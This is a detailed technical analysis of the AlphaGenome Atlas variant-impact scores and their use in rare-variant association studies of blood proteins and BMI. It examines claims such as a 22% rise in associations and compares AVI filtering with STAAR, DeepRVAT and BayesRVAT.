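There are reasons to expect either result. AVI combines several kinds of evidence, and a variant that disrupts gene expression may be more likely to matter if it is at a conserved position. But conservation may be a poor guide to which variants change blood protein levels. A filter based on one type of AlphaGenome prediction, such as splicing, could also select variants that all act in a similar way, whereas AVI would mix them with variants that scored highly for other reasons.

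The comparison would also help show where the 22% came from. AVI includes two measures of conservation, so a gain from AVI filters is not necessarily a gain from AlphaGenome. Conservation alone probably doesn't explain most of it, because filtering by GERP scores added little in the 2025 study. But GERP is an older measure than the ones in AVI, and conservation might be more useful in combination with AlphaGenome's predictions than by itself. Testing a score like AVI but without the AlphaGenome features, on the same sets, would show how much of the gain depends on AlphaGenome.

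### Common misreadings of the 22%

The 22% figure is an increase in the number of associations found, not in the accuracy of diagnoses made with the Atlas. The analysis had no patients to diagnose and no correct answers to compare with. Readers could easily get the wrong impression from the University of Exeter's announcement. Before giving the result, it says that the higher a variant's score, "the more likely it is that the variant causes disease", which the protein analysis did not test.

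The 22% increase is in the number of associations, not in the share of variation in protein levels that they explain. An association explains roughly z²/N of the variation, where z is the number of standard errors between the estimated effect and zero, and N is the number of people. One that just passes the 2025 threshold, with a z-score of 5.75 in 54,189 people, explains about 0.06% of the variation in one protein. Rare variants have so few carriers that even a large effect changes the overall variation very little. In the 2025 study, all the independent pQTLs near a protein's gene, common and rare, together explained an average of 4.1%. A new rare-variant association can therefore help researchers understand how a gene works while adding almost nothing to predictions of most people's protein levels.

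The 22% increase also applies only to associations with sets of rare variants. Google DeepMind's phrase "22% more non-coding genetic associations" could be read as including common variants and rare variants tested singly, which the filter did not affect. The 2025 study found 961 rare non-coding associations, 357 with sets of variants and 604 with single variants. A 22% increase in the set associations would have added 79, increasing the total by 8%.

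Google DeepMind adds that the new associations would otherwise have been undetectable in the statistical noise. That is true only for the sets, people and threshold that Hawkes used. A larger sample could bring many of the same associations past the threshold without the filter, because z-scores grow with the square root of the number of carriers. A set with an unfiltered z-score of 5 would need about a third more people to reach 5.75. A set more heavily diluted by inactive variants, with an unfiltered z-score of 2, would need more than eight times as many people, or about 450,000, which is close to the whole of UK Biobank.

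## Two protein genes in detail: PLA2G7 and EGLN1

Google DeepMind names two of the proteins in the analysis, PLA2G7 and EGLN1. According to its announcement, Hawkes could "pinpoint specific regulatory variants driving the abundance" of both, and the University of Exeter uses the same words. The phrase combines three claims that need different evidence:

- A set of variants is associated with the protein's level.
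- A particular variant in the set causes the change.
- The variant acts through the mechanism that AlphaGenome predicted.

### What PLA2G7 does

PLA2G7 is an enzyme that immune cells, mainly macrophages, release into the blood, where most of it travels on LDL cholesterol particles. It breaks down fats damaged by oxygen and platelet-activating factor, a fatty molecule that promotes inflammation. Breaking down the damaged fats releases products that also promote inflammation, so researchers have long disagreed about whether the enzyme protects or harms arteries. Darapladib, a drug that blocks the enzyme, missed its main goal in two trials with nearly 29,000 heart patients in total.

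DeepMind describes PLA2G7 as "linked to aging" without explanation. This probably refers to 2022 research in which the PLA2G7 gene was less active in the fat tissue of people who ate less for two years, and old mice without the gene had less inflammation. Hawkes studied what changes the level of the protein, not how that level affects health, so his result adds nothing to the evidence on ageing.

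### From 526 variants to four

Hawkes tested a region upstream of the gene (just before its start), with and without filters. Switzerland Omics gives the number of variants, the test and the P value for each version. The last column lists the P values converted to z-scores.

| Filter | Variants | Test | P value | Equivalent z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 |
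| JARVIS | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.6 |
| AVI, top 1% | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.4 |

The JARVIS filter reduced the P value about 300-fold, and the AVI filter reduced it a further 200-fold or so. JARVIS alone would have been enough to detect the association, even at a threshold of 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The AVI filter's main contribution was a much shorter list of variants and an estimate of their effect, which ACAT-O does not provide. Carriers of the four variants had PLA2G7 levels 1.73 SD lower on average.

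SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026) describes a region, evidently this one, in which the researchers narrowed 526 candidates to four. The filter removed the other 522 variants because of their low scores. Some of them may still affect PLA2G7, although the article's description could suggest that the researchers had ruled them out.

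### How many people carry the four variants

Switzerland Omics does not give the number of carriers, but the effect and the P value allow a rough estimate. Dividing the effect by the z-score gives a standard error of 1.73 / 7.37, or about 0.235 SD. Since the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of carriers,

carriers ≈ 1 / 0.235² ≈ 18

This assumes that protein levels vary by 1 SD among people with the same covariates. If the covariates explained 30% of the variation, the estimate would fall to about 13.

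With 18 carriers, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is −1.27 to −2.19 SD. The true effect is probably smaller than the estimated 1.73 SD, because the result had to pass a strict threshold and DeepMind then chose it as an example. A set with 18 carriers needs an estimated effect of at least 1.35 SD to pass the threshold from the 2025 study.

The result would be difficult to replicate in most other cohorts. About one in 3,000 people carried the variants (18 of 54,189), so a study of 10,000 people would have about three carriers if the variants were equally common there. It may have none, because very rare variants often occur only in particular families or populations.

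The rest of UK Biobank is a better prospect, because its roughly 436,000 participants with whole genomes should include about 145 carriers, enough to reduce the standard error to 0.08 SD. In January 2025 UK Biobank announced a project to measure proteins across the whole cohort. But the project also uses Olink's method, so it could repeat any error caused by the antibodies.

### Whether one variant dominates the set

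The 18 carriers may be spread evenly over the four variants or concentrated in one. If each variant had four or five carriers and the same effect, its expected z-score would be about 3.7, well below the 6.3 that the 2025 study required for single variants, and only pooling could reveal the association. If one variant had 14 or more carriers, it would probably reach that threshold without pooling.

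If only the four variants affect the protein, the results for the larger sets must have come mainly from SKAT or ACAT-V, because a burden test would have given much weaker results. Even if each of the other 522 variants had just one carrier, the average effect across all 540 carriers would be about −0.06 SD, and the burden z-score would be only 1.3. If the JARVIS set included all four variants, its burden z-score would be at most about 4.5.

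But by default, REGENIE pools variants with ten or fewer copies in those tests, and with 18 carriers in total, at most one of the four variants can have more than ten. If Hawkes kept the default, one variant probably has about 15 of the 18 carriers. It would then be significant in a single-variant test, and the example would show little benefit from pooling.

Alternatively, Hawkes may have changed the default, in which case SKAT could have detected four variants with a few carriers each. Or the AVI filter may have removed other variants in the region that also affect PLA2G7. A table of carriers and effects for each variant would show which explanation is correct.

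The answer also affects how impressive the filter's choice was. A random selection of four from the 526 variants would include all the active ones about once in three billion attempts if there are four, but about once in 130 if a single variant accounts for the signal. Even the latter is unlikely for a single region chosen in advance, but PLA2G7 was picked as a successful example from a search of 2,028 proteins.

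### Comparison with losing one copy of the gene

At this frequency, almost every carrier has one altered copy of the region and one normal copy. A variant upstream of a gene normally affects only the copy of the gene on the same chromosome, so even a variant that silenced that copy completely should leave about half the protein.

Disabling variants in PLA2G7 fit this expectation. The best known, V279F, replaces one amino acid in the enzyme and is common in East Asia. About one person in 25 in Japan has two copies and essentially no enzyme activity in their blood. People with one copy have about half the usual activity.

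Clinical studies have typically found that the standard deviation of PLA2G7 levels is a quarter to a third of the average. If the logarithm of the level follows a bell curve, a person at the average who lost half their PLA2G7 would move down by 2.2 to 2.8 SD. The 1.73 SD drop would then be a loss of about 35–43% of the protein, or roughly 70–85% of what one copy of the gene produces. The true loss would be somewhat larger than this estimate, because noise in the Olink measurements increases the standard deviation.

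The effect is therefore large but plausible for one altered copy. Even the far end of the confidence interval, −2.19 SD, would mean losing only about 42–51% of the protein. A drop of 4 SD would have been suspicious because it would require losing more protein than one copy makes.

The PLA2G7 estimate also fits the Exeter team's results for other proteins. In the 2025 study, significant disabling variants had an average effect of about 2.0 SD, and significant amino-acid changes had an average effect of about 1.6 SD. Like the PLA2G7 estimate, those averages are skewed towards large effects.

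*Predicting expression-altering promoter mutations with deep learning* (2025) describes PromoterAI, a neural network that predicts which promoter variants alter gene expression. In data from thousands of people, the predicted variants were associated with unusually high or low levels of both RNA and protein. Natural selection also tended to keep these variants rare, which would fit the low frequency of the PLA2G7 variants.

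But the four variants may not all be in the promoter. At the variant density in the Exeter team's preprint, 526 variants would span about 5,000 letters of DNA, far more than a typical promoter. The Atlas sample was larger, so its variants were probably denser and the region shorter, but the region could still include an enhancer.

### Cause and mechanism at PLA2G7

The evidence for an association is strong. The P value for the AVI set would pass even a Bonferroni correction for 86 million tests, and the JARVIS set gives a similar result. The two results are not independent, because they come from the same region and the same people.

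The size of the effect also suggests that most carriers have a variant that itself lowers the protein. If losing a whole copy of the gene lowers the protein by 2.2 to 2.8 SD, an average drop of 1.73 SD means that at least 60–80% of carriers must have such a variant, unless chance has exaggerated the drop.

That variant might not be one of the four. If 15 of the 18 carriers inherited one upstream variant from a common ancestor, they might also share a coding variant that damages the enzyme or interferes with the antibodies that detect it. Adjusting for coding variants, as in the 2025 study, would rule out most such variants, but not one missing from the data, such as a large deletion that removes part of the gene.

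Four variants with independent origins would be much less vulnerable to this problem, because their carriers would be unlikely to share the same hidden variant. The case for a causal role would be considerably stronger if each variant had a few carriers with low PLA2G7 than if one variant accounted for nearly all of these carriers. The burden test doesn't distinguish between these situations.

The case for the predicted mechanism is even weaker. Switzerland Omics does not report which AVI inputs produced the four variants' high scores, and warns that a successful AVI result "cannot automatically be attributed to a particular AlphaGenome molecular prediction".

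Researchers who know the four variants can use the Atlas for a first check of the simplest explanation for the association, which is that the variants reduce the amount of PLA2G7 RNA in macrophages. If AlphaGenome predicts a clear fall in macrophages for each variant, its predictions match the direction of the blood measurements and suggest a likely cell type. If it predicts a rise, or a change only in an unrelated gene, the AVI filter found a useful set of variants for the wrong reason.

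The size of the predicted fall would be harder to use. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* quotes AlphaGenome's developers warning that calibration "might also differ for different classes of variants / predicted modalities". A predicted halving of RNA for one variant may therefore not be comparable with the same prediction for another. Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, told SiliconANGLE that AlphaGenome works well for variants that affect promoters or splicing but less well for those that affect enhancers.

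The choice of cell type also adds uncertainty, because macrophages change their gene activity as they respond to infection or take up fat. Gayoso and colleagues found that existing sequence models distinguish poorly between related cell states, and designed AlphaGenome 2 partly to improve on this. Running it on the four variants could show whether the predicted effect depends on the macrophage's state. Confirming the mechanism would still require introducing the variants into suitable cells and measuring the gene's RNA.

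### EGLN1

EGLN1, also known as PHD2, is an enzyme that helps cells respond to a lack of oxygen. It uses oxygen to mark proteins called hypoxia-inducible factors (HIFs) for destruction. When oxygen is scarce, this reaction slows and HIFs accumulate. HIFs turn on genes that help the body cope, including the gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that increases red blood cell production. Some people who inherit one damaged copy of EGLN1 have too many red blood cells.

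DeepMind and the University of Exeter report only that Hawkes found regulatory variants that affect the level of EGLN1 in the blood. They do not give the number of variants, their positions, the predicted mechanism, the P value, or the size or direction of the effect. Switzerland Omics does not discuss the gene. The announcements therefore support an association between a set of variants and EGLN1 levels, but they do not give enough detail to judge its strength, the role of any one variant or the mechanism.

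The effect would also be harder to interpret than for PLA2G7. EGLN1 works inside cells, so the protein in a blood sample has probably leaked from damaged or dying cells. Its level depends on both how many cells leak and how much EGLN1 each one makes, and the leaking cells may not be the ones where the protein's response to oxygen matters most.

EGLN1 is also part of a feedback loop, because HIFs turn on the EGLN1 gene. A variant that reduces EGLN1 should allow HIFs to accumulate, and they would then partly restore its expression. AlphaGenome predicts the direct effect of a DNA change, and SiliconANGLE notes that the model has difficulty with indirect effects that involve changes in regulatory proteins. AlphaGenome could therefore correctly predict that a variant weakens the EGLN1 promoter and still overestimate how much protein the cell loses.

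Red blood cell counts could be used to test whether the variants matter in the body. UK Biobank has these counts for nearly all of its participants, so Hawkes could compare carriers with non-carriers in a group about nine times as large as the one with protein data. If the variants reduce EGLN1 in the kidney cells that make erythropoietin, carriers should tend to have more red blood cells. A normal count would be harder to interpret, because the variants might act only in other cells or the feedback might compensate for them.

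## Body mass index: 19 genomic regions

For his second analysis, Hawkes turned from blood proteins to body mass index. He started with hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in UK Biobank, kept the 1% with the highest predicted impact, and found 19 regions of the genome associated with BMI. Google DeepMind has published little else about the search. Its announcement does not include:

- the number of people or their ancestry
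- the statistical test and the significance threshold
- the size of the regions and how Hawkes defined them
- the size or direction of any effect, or the number of carriers
- the genes in or near the regions
- how many regions lie near common variants already linked to BMI
- any comparison without the filter, or any attempt to repeat the result in another cohort.

The University of Exeter doesn't give the number 19, and Switzerland Omics discusses only the protein analysis. Google DeepMind describes the BMI search as taking the protein approach "even further", so each region is probably a stretch of DNA where a filtered set of rare variants, tested together, was associated with BMI. But geneticists also use "region" for the area around a single associated variant, so the word could mean that here.

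### Why BMI is a harder test than a protein

A regulatory variant affects BMI only indirectly. Suppose it lowers a protein by 1.5 SD, and each SD of that protein changes BMI by 0.05 SD. The variant then changes BMI by 0.075 SD. To reach a z-score of 5.75, the threshold for sets in the 2025 protein study, Hawkes would need about 15 carriers for the effect on the protein but about 5,900 for the effect on BMI. UK Biobank has BMI data for only about nine times as many people as it has protein data.

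The Atlas filter also helps less with BMI. A variant that destroys the promoter of a gene active only in the skin may rightly get a high AVI score, yet it probably has no effect on body weight. Hawkes cannot easily rule out such variants because BMI, unlike a protein, has no encoding gene to start from. The filter can pick out the disruptive variants within a region, but it cannot identify which regions are relevant to weight.

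The search is also hard to narrow by cell type. Appetite depends on the brain, but fat tissue, muscle, the gut and the liver also influence weight, and an AVI score does not show which of them a variant affects.

The main difficulty is that a BMI association could turn up anywhere in the genome, which makes it harder to check against known biology. The number of tests matters less, since searching the whole genome for one trait probably covers less DNA in total than the protein analysis did.

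### The same search without the Atlas

Seven months before the Atlas release, the Exeter team published a study of height, BMI and waist-hip ratio that did not use AlphaGenome. In *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026) analysed 447,461 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. They grouped rare variants much as they had in the 2025 protein study and used the same threshold for sets. The table shows the associations that remained after they adjusted for variants already linked to each trait.

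| Associations | Height | BMI | Waist-hip ratio, adjusted for BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single variants with a frequency below 1% | 137 | 13 | 10 |
| Sets of rare coding variants | 114 | 8 | 3 |
| Sets of rare non-coding variants | 26 | 25 | 0 |

The team already had 25 non-coding BMI associations without the Atlas. Those came from many kinds of sets, while the 19 regions came only from highly ranked variants, and one region could contain several of the 25 associations. The lower count therefore doesn't show that the filter made the search worse. The Atlas's contribution depends on how far the two lists overlap. If most of the 19 regions are new, the Atlas found signals that the older methods had missed; otherwise, it gave the team a shorter list of candidate variants in places they already knew about.

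In one of the coding results, people with a variant that cuts short the protein made by the gene UBR3 had a BMI 2.64 kg/m² higher on average, which is about 8 kg for someone 1.75 metres tall. BMI has an SD of a little under 5 kg/m² in UK Biobank, so the difference is about 0.55 SD. The published confidence interval, 1.78 to 3.51 kg/m², implies roughly 120 carriers.

The UBR3 result also suggests that Hawkes's Atlas search included more people than the 54,000 in the protein analysis. A group that size would have about 14 UBR3 carriers, giving an expected z-score of only 2. Finding 19 regions in that group would require much larger effects, so he probably used most of the cohort.

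### Why the non-coding BMI results need replication

Hawkes and colleagues tried to replicate their 2026 findings in 225,515 participants of All of Us, an American cohort. There, 91 of 118 sets of coding variants had a P value below 0.05, but only six of 50 sets of non-coding variants did, where chance alone would produce two or three. Three of the six also passed a threshold corrected for 50 tests, so at least some of the non-coding associations are probably real.

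A true association could fail to replicate for several reasons. All of Us had half as many people, and many of its participants have African or Latin American ancestry. Very rare variants also differ between cohorts, so a set defined by the same rule contains largely different variants in each. This matters less for coding sets, in which many variants damage the protein in a similar way. If one or two active variants produced a non-coding association in UK Biobank and nobody in All of Us carries them, the set there may contain only variants that have no effect.

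The table suggests that false associations may also be a problem. Height has ten times as many single-variant associations as BMI and 14 times as many coding sets, but almost the same number of non-coding sets. If the ratio for non-coding sets were similar to the other two, BMI would have only two or three associations to height's 26.

The shape of the BMI distribution could explain some of the excess. The team based its threshold on random traits that follow a bell curve, but BMI has a long upper tail. Someone with a BMI of 60 is nearly 7 SD above the UK Biobank average, enough for a set to pass the threshold with that person as its only carrier. Converting BMI to a bell curve by rank, as the team did with protein levels, would put even the highest BMI among the 447,461 people only about 4.7 SD above average. If the association tests used BMI without this conversion, a few carriers with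 very high BMIs could have produced some of the 25 results.

The same problem could affect the 19 Atlas regions, particularly if the filtered sets are small. Hawkes could check for this by listing the carriers' BMIs for each region and repeating the tests on rank-converted values.

Replication in All of Us would be especially informative for Atlas-filtered sets, because the AVI cut-off would select a new group of rare variants, many of them absent from UK Biobank. If carriers of these variants also had unusually high or low BMIs, this would show that the result does not depend on a few people in UK Biobank and that the score can identify relevant variants in people it has not been tested on.

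A quicker check is whether the 19 regions lie near common variants already linked to BMI. Earlier studies had found 941 of these variants. The DNA within 35,000 base pairs of them covers only about 2% of the genome, so fewer than one of 19 randomly placed regions would be expected to lie there. If several of the 19 do, those several are unlikely to be chance findings. Regions elsewhere could still be real. In the 2026 study, two BMI associations with sets of variants had some support in All of Us even though they were more than 1.7 million base pairs from the nearest of the 941.

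### How much rare variants contribute to BMI and height

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people. Older family studies estimated it at about 80% for height. The 12,111 common variants found in a study of 5.4 million people explain about 40% of the variation in height, so geneticists have long suspected that rare variants, most of them non-coding, account for much of the remaining heritability.

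In the 2026 study, Hawkes and colleagues estimated how much all variants together contribute to the trait, including those with effects too weak to detect individually. They compared people's genetic similarity with their similarity in the trait, using 343,451 people who were not closely related, and divided the result among variants of different frequencies.

| Share of variation in the trait | Height | BMI |
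|---|---|---|
| All variants with a frequency above 0.01% | 74.4% | 30.9% |
| Of which variants between 0.01% and 1% | 8.4% | 0.04% |

Rare variants contribute modestly to height and almost nothing to BMI. The BMI estimate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so rare variants could explain close to 3% of the variation in BMI, or about a tenth of its heritability. These estimates combine coding and non-coding variants, so the non-coding share could be smaller.

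The estimates also leave out variants with a frequency below 0.01%, which make up most of the variants in an aggregate test. When the team included them for height, the total came to 100.5% of the variation, which would leave none for the environment to explain. The team suspected that differences in ancestry had inflated the figure. After correcting for this, it estimated that these very rare variants account for about 5% of the variation in height. It made no such estimate for BMI.

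Real associations can contribute very little to heritability. In a sample of 447,461, a region with a z-score of 5.75 explains about 0.007% of the variation in BMI, and 19 such regions together explain about 0.14%. The heritability estimate is far too imprecise to detect an amount that small. But it does suggest that better filters will not uncover a large genetic component of BMI among variants with frequencies above 0.01%. Better filters would mainly help identify genes and regulatory DNA that affect weight.

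Rare variants seem to help identify the responsible genes partly because they tend to occur near common variants. Of 75 low-frequency and rare variants associated with height that also had support in All of Us, 64 (85%) lay within 35,000 base pairs of one of the 12,111 common variants, in stretches that cover 21% of the genome. The 97% in the paper's abstract uses a distance of 100,000 base pairs, and those stretches cover 44% of the genome. A common variant usually has a tiny effect and is inherited with many neighbouring variants, which makes the responsible gene hard to identify without other evidence, such as a nearby rare variant with a large effect.

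### What the height studies found after locating a region

Research on height shows how a region can be investigated further. In their 2024 study, *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals*, the Exeter team found that height was associated with a set of highly conserved variants in and near the gene for miRNA-497, a small regulatory RNA. In 2026, with more than twice as many UK Biobank genomes, they traced part of the association to one inserted letter within the RNA itself. Carriers were 3.8 cm taller on average, and the result replicated strongly in All of Us. The rest of the association came from variants in the promoter. The team concluded that some variants change how much of the RNA cells make, while the insertion changes which targets the RNA can attach to.

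Rare non-coding variants can also identify genes that studies of coding variants miss. In 2026, Hawkes and colleagues associated height with variants in the 5′ UTR of FGF18, although coding variants in the gene showed no association. The UK Biobank data contained only three variants that cut the protein short, perhaps because losing a copy of the gene is often fatal. A regulatory variant that only adjusts the gene's activity may be survivable.

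The FGF18 set would be difficult for an AVI filter. Among its more frequent variants, estimated effects on height ranged from an increase of 6.7 cm to a decrease of 2.9 cm, and four of the eight variants were different changes at the same position. AVI can score those four changes separately, but it probably would not distinguish the variants that increase height from those that reduce it.

*最全面人类基因突变分子效应图谱发布* (刘, 2026) reports that Hawkes plans to extend the Atlas analysis to height and other traits. Height would be a better test of the filter than BMI because rare variants contribute more to height, and because the team already has a set of replicated non-coding associations for height that a good filter should recover.

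### What researchers can do with the 19 regions

Within each region, the filter should give researchers a short list of variants to investigate first. They can check which genes the Atlas predicts those variants will affect, and whether coding variants in the same genes are also associated with BMI. They can then introduce the most promising variants into cells and measure what changes.

Enhancers can act at a distance, so the gene nearest a variant may not be the one it affects. Even when the gene is known, how the variant affects it may remain unclear. The 2026 study found two rare variants upstream of IGF2BP2 that were both associated with a lower waist-hip ratio but had different effects on other traits, including height. The team suspected that the variants regulate the gene in different ways.

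Besides a region's location, a drug developer would need to know which gene to target, in which tissue, whether to raise or lower the gene's activity, and what else would change as a result. The published information about the 19 regions includes none of these other details.

The regions also help little in predicting a person's weight, because few people carry any of the variants. Predictions of BMI instead rely on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants across the genome. The best score in *Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (2025), based on data from up to 5.1 million people, explained 17.6% of the variation in BMI among UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, but only 2.2% among rural Ugandans. Adding 19 regions that each just pass the threshold would raise the 17.6% to about 17.7%.

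## Filtering, weighting and learning from predictions in other cohort studies

Hawkes used the Atlas as a filter, keeping only variants with predictions above a cut-off. Researchers can also keep every variant and give more weight to those with high predictions, or train a model on the predictions and people's traits together. Both alternatives are older than the Atlas, and neither requires a fixed cut-off.

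### Filters

A filter needs one score and one cut-off, and it produces a smaller set of variants for an ordinary aggregate test. Hawkes and colleagues filtered variants with JARVIS, GERP and CADD in their 2026 study of height and BMI. The method is easy to check, because anyone with access to the data can list the variants that remain and count their carriers.

The cut-off discards the differences between scores on the same side of it. A cut-off of 20 excludes a variant that scores 19.9 as well as one that scores 1, and it treats variants that score 20 and 40 equally. Nobody has shown that 20 is the best cut-off.

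A filter also has the weaknesses of the score it uses. Google DeepMind tested AVI on ClinVar, a public database of variants that laboratories and experts have classified by whether they cause disease. For variants in introns, AVI scored 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the next-best method scored 0.44. In the 5′ UTR, AVI scored 0.26, slightly below the 0.27 scored by GPN-Star-V, a model based on evolutionary conservation. In the Exeter team's 2025 study, variants associated with protein levels were concentrated in the 5′ UTR, so a filter that relies on AVI alone could miss useful variants there.

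### Weights

The best-known weighting method is STAAR, which Xihao Li, Zilin Li and colleagues published in 2020. It takes several annotations for each variant, such as conservation and predicted damage, and runs the burden test, SKAT and ACAT-V once for each annotation. In the burden test, the annotation adds a factor πⱼ to the usual formula:

T = (Σⱼ πⱼ × wⱼ × Sⱼ)²

Here Sⱼ is the score for variant j and wⱼ is its weight based on frequency, as in the ordinary burden test. STAAR calculates πⱼ from the variant's rank on the annotation:

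πⱼ = 1 − 10^(−annotation score / 10)

The annotation score uses the same scale as AVI, so researchers could add AVI to STAAR without converting it. A variant with an AVI score of 3 would get a factor of 0.5, one with a score of 10 would get 0.9, and one with a score of 20 would get 0.99.

STAAR also runs each test without any annotation, then combines all the results into one P value with the Cauchy method, so researchers don't have to guess which annotation suits a trait. With ten annotations and two choices of frequency weights, STAAR would combine 66 P values. If only one of them were small, its z-score would have to reach about 6.4 instead of 5.75 to pass the 2025 threshold for sets. The increase needed is usually smaller, because a real signal tends to appear in several tests.

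The main weakness of these weights is that a variant in the top 10% counts almost as much as one in the top 0.1%, and inactive variants still add noise. The table shows expected z-scores from a burden test on the set used earlier to illustrate dilution, which has 500 variants with five carriers each. Five active variants lower a protein by 1.5 SD. The other 495 are spread evenly over the ranks, so about five of them score 20 or more. The columns differ in how many of the active variants score at least 20; the other active variants score between 10 and 20.

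| Use of the AVI score | All five score 20+ | Two score 20+ | One scores 20+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| STAAR's factor as the weight | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AVI itself as the weight | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Keep variants that score 10+ | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Keep variants that score 20+ | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The strict filter does far better than the weights when the score ranks all five active variants near the top. It loses most of this advantage when three of them fall below the cut-off, and does worse than using AVI as a weight when four do. STAAR's weights give similar results in all three cases, but they barely improve on using no score at all. (STAAR also includes SKAT and ACAT-V, which would cope better with so many inactive variants.)

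STAAR's weights should help more in sets that are already fairly selective. STAARpipeline, a 2022 extension of the method, first sorts non-coding variants into promoters, enhancers, UTRs and other categories, then applies the weights within each. Researchers could do something similar with the Atlas by filtering out only the lowest-ranked variants and weighting the rest.

Unlike filtering, weighting can account for the direction of a variant's effect, because weights can be negative. In the earlier example of five active variants, the burden z-score fell from 7.5 to 1.5 because three variants lowered a protein and two raised it. If researchers gave positive weights to variants that AlphaGenome predicts will raise expression and negative weights to the others, the z-score would return to 7.5 if all five predictions were correct, or to 4.5 if one were wrong. Researchers would have to take the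 directions from AlphaGenome's expression predictions, not from AVI.

### Learned scores

In both methods above, researchers decide in advance how much an annotation should count. DeepRVAT, which Brian Clarke, Eva Holtkamp and colleagues published in 2024, learns this from people's traits. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary burden tests and SKAT identify some genes that are associated with traits.
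2. For each person and each of these genes, a neural network takes the annotations of all the rare variants the person carries in the gene and produces one number, the gene impairment score.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the impairment scores predict the traits as well as possible. The same network serves all the genes and traits.
4. The trained network scores every other gene, and researchers test whether people with higher scores for a gene have different traits.

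The network can learn combinations that nobody specified, for example that a predicted splicing change matters more when the variant is very rare. It also produces one score per gene, so researchers don't need to test many versions of the same set. DeepRVAT calculates each person's scores with networks trained on other people to avoid a circular result.

The main difficulty with non-coding DNA is finding enough examples to learn from. DeepRVAT used exome data and could start from well-established links between damaged genes and traits, but the Exeter team's 2025 study found only 357 associations with non-coding sets. An impairment score is also less suitable for regulatory variants than for variants that damage a gene, because regulatory variants can increase the amount of protein, as about a third did in the Exeter study.

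Protein data could help, because researchers already know which gene encodes each protein. They could train a network on rare variants near the genes for half of the proteins and test it on the other half. They wouldn't need to find associations first, though most of the training variants would have no effect.

*BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* describes a method that needs less data. Researchers begin with prior assumptions about how much each annotation matters. BayesRVAT then updates these assumptions for each gene and trait and uses them to calculate a burden score. Splicing predictions can therefore have more weight for one gene than for another, whereas DeepRVAT applies the same network to every gene. The drawback is that a gene with few carriers provides little evidence, so its result depends largely on the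 prior assumptions. Combining BayesRVAT with existing tests produced further discoveries, which suggests that the methods detect partly different signals.

Other researchers have also applied machine learning to annotations across the whole genome. *Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations* (2025) trains neural networks to predict a variant's effect on a trait, accounting for the way people inherit neighbouring variants together. *Incorporating LLM Embeddings for Variation Across the Human Genome* (2025) uses a language model to turn each variant's annotations into a list of numbers, then combines the lists for each person to predict disease risk. Neither method tests groups of rare variants, so their results are not comparable with those of the Atlas filter.

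### Comparing the reported gains

The studies behind the four methods used different cohorts, traits and types of variant.

| Method | Cohort and traits | Variants | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas filter | UK Biobank, 2,028 blood proteins | Non-coding | 22% more associations with sets |
| STAAR | TOPMed, an American sequencing programme; four blood lipid measurements | Coding and non-coding | New associations with LDL cholesterol, including one at the gene NPC1L1 |
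| DeepRVAT | UK Biobank, 34 measured traits and 63 yes-or-no traits | Mostly coding | Substantially more genes than earlier tests |
| BayesRVAT | UK Biobank, blood traits | Grouped by gene | 10.2% more associations |

The 22% does not mean that the Atlas filter is twice as good as BayesRVAT. Methods that group variants by gene usually start with good annotations, since many damaging variants can be identified from the genetic code. This leaves less room for improvement than in non-coding DNA, where older scores had added little. A change in a gene also affects the blood level of its own protein more directly than it affects most other traits.

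The percentages also combine two separate contributions, the quality of the predictions and the way each method uses them. A fair comparison would separate the two by using each set of predictions with each method. For example, researchers could use both JARVIS and AVI as a filter, as weights and as inputs to a learned score. They would need to keep several things the same:

- The participants, proteins, regions and frequency limit.
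- The aggregate tests and the adjustment for known variants nearby.
- The number of cut-offs or weights tried per region, with a threshold that comes from running each complete procedure on random traits.
- The strictness of the filters. At PLA2G7, AVI kept far fewer variants than JARVIS, so part of its advantage there could come from a stricter cut-off.

A learned score also needs different people for training and testing, which leaves fewer people for the test. The other methods should then be tested on the same smaller group.

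Repeating the comparison of filters and weights in a second cohort would show whether the method that performed best was just the one best suited to UK Biobank. *Systematic common and rare variant association testing in 392,030 whole genomes* (Lu, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) used data from All of Us, the American cohort in which the Exeter team tried to replicate its height and BMI results. A comparison for height could use the same genomes.

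### Looking up scores instead of computing them

Researchers routinely looked up annotations for whole cohorts before the Atlas. FAVOR, a database that existed by 2023, has more than 160 types of annotation for about 8.8 billion possible single-letter changes, according to *Incorporating LLM Embeddings for Variation Across the Human Genome*. These annotations include conservation scores, allele frequencies and measurements of how DNA is packed. The Atlas adds AlphaGenome's predictions for each change.

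For a cohort like UK Biobank, the saving in computing time is large. At one second per variant, running AlphaGenome on a billion variants would take one processor about 32 years. Google Cloud lists high-end Nvidia processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each as the hardware for running the model. Researchers can also send variants to Google's servers through the AlphaGenome API, but Google DeepMind recommends this for thousands of predictions, not millions.

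Switzerland Omics lists three files that researchers can download:

| File | Size | Possible use in a cohort study |
|---|---|---|
| AVI scores | 88.5 GB | Filtering or weighting by overall impact |
| Splicing scores | 20.6 GB | Building sets of variants that probably disrupt splicing |
| AVI feature attributions | 283.9 GB | Checking why variants scored highly |

A filter that keeps only the 1% of changes with an AVI score of 20 or more would need even less space, roughly 1 GB if they compress as well as the rest. Researchers can copy such a file to UK Biobank's platform and match it to the participants' variants there, so no genetic data has to leave. A learned score that used AlphaGenome's separate predictions for each tissue would need much more of the full petabyte.

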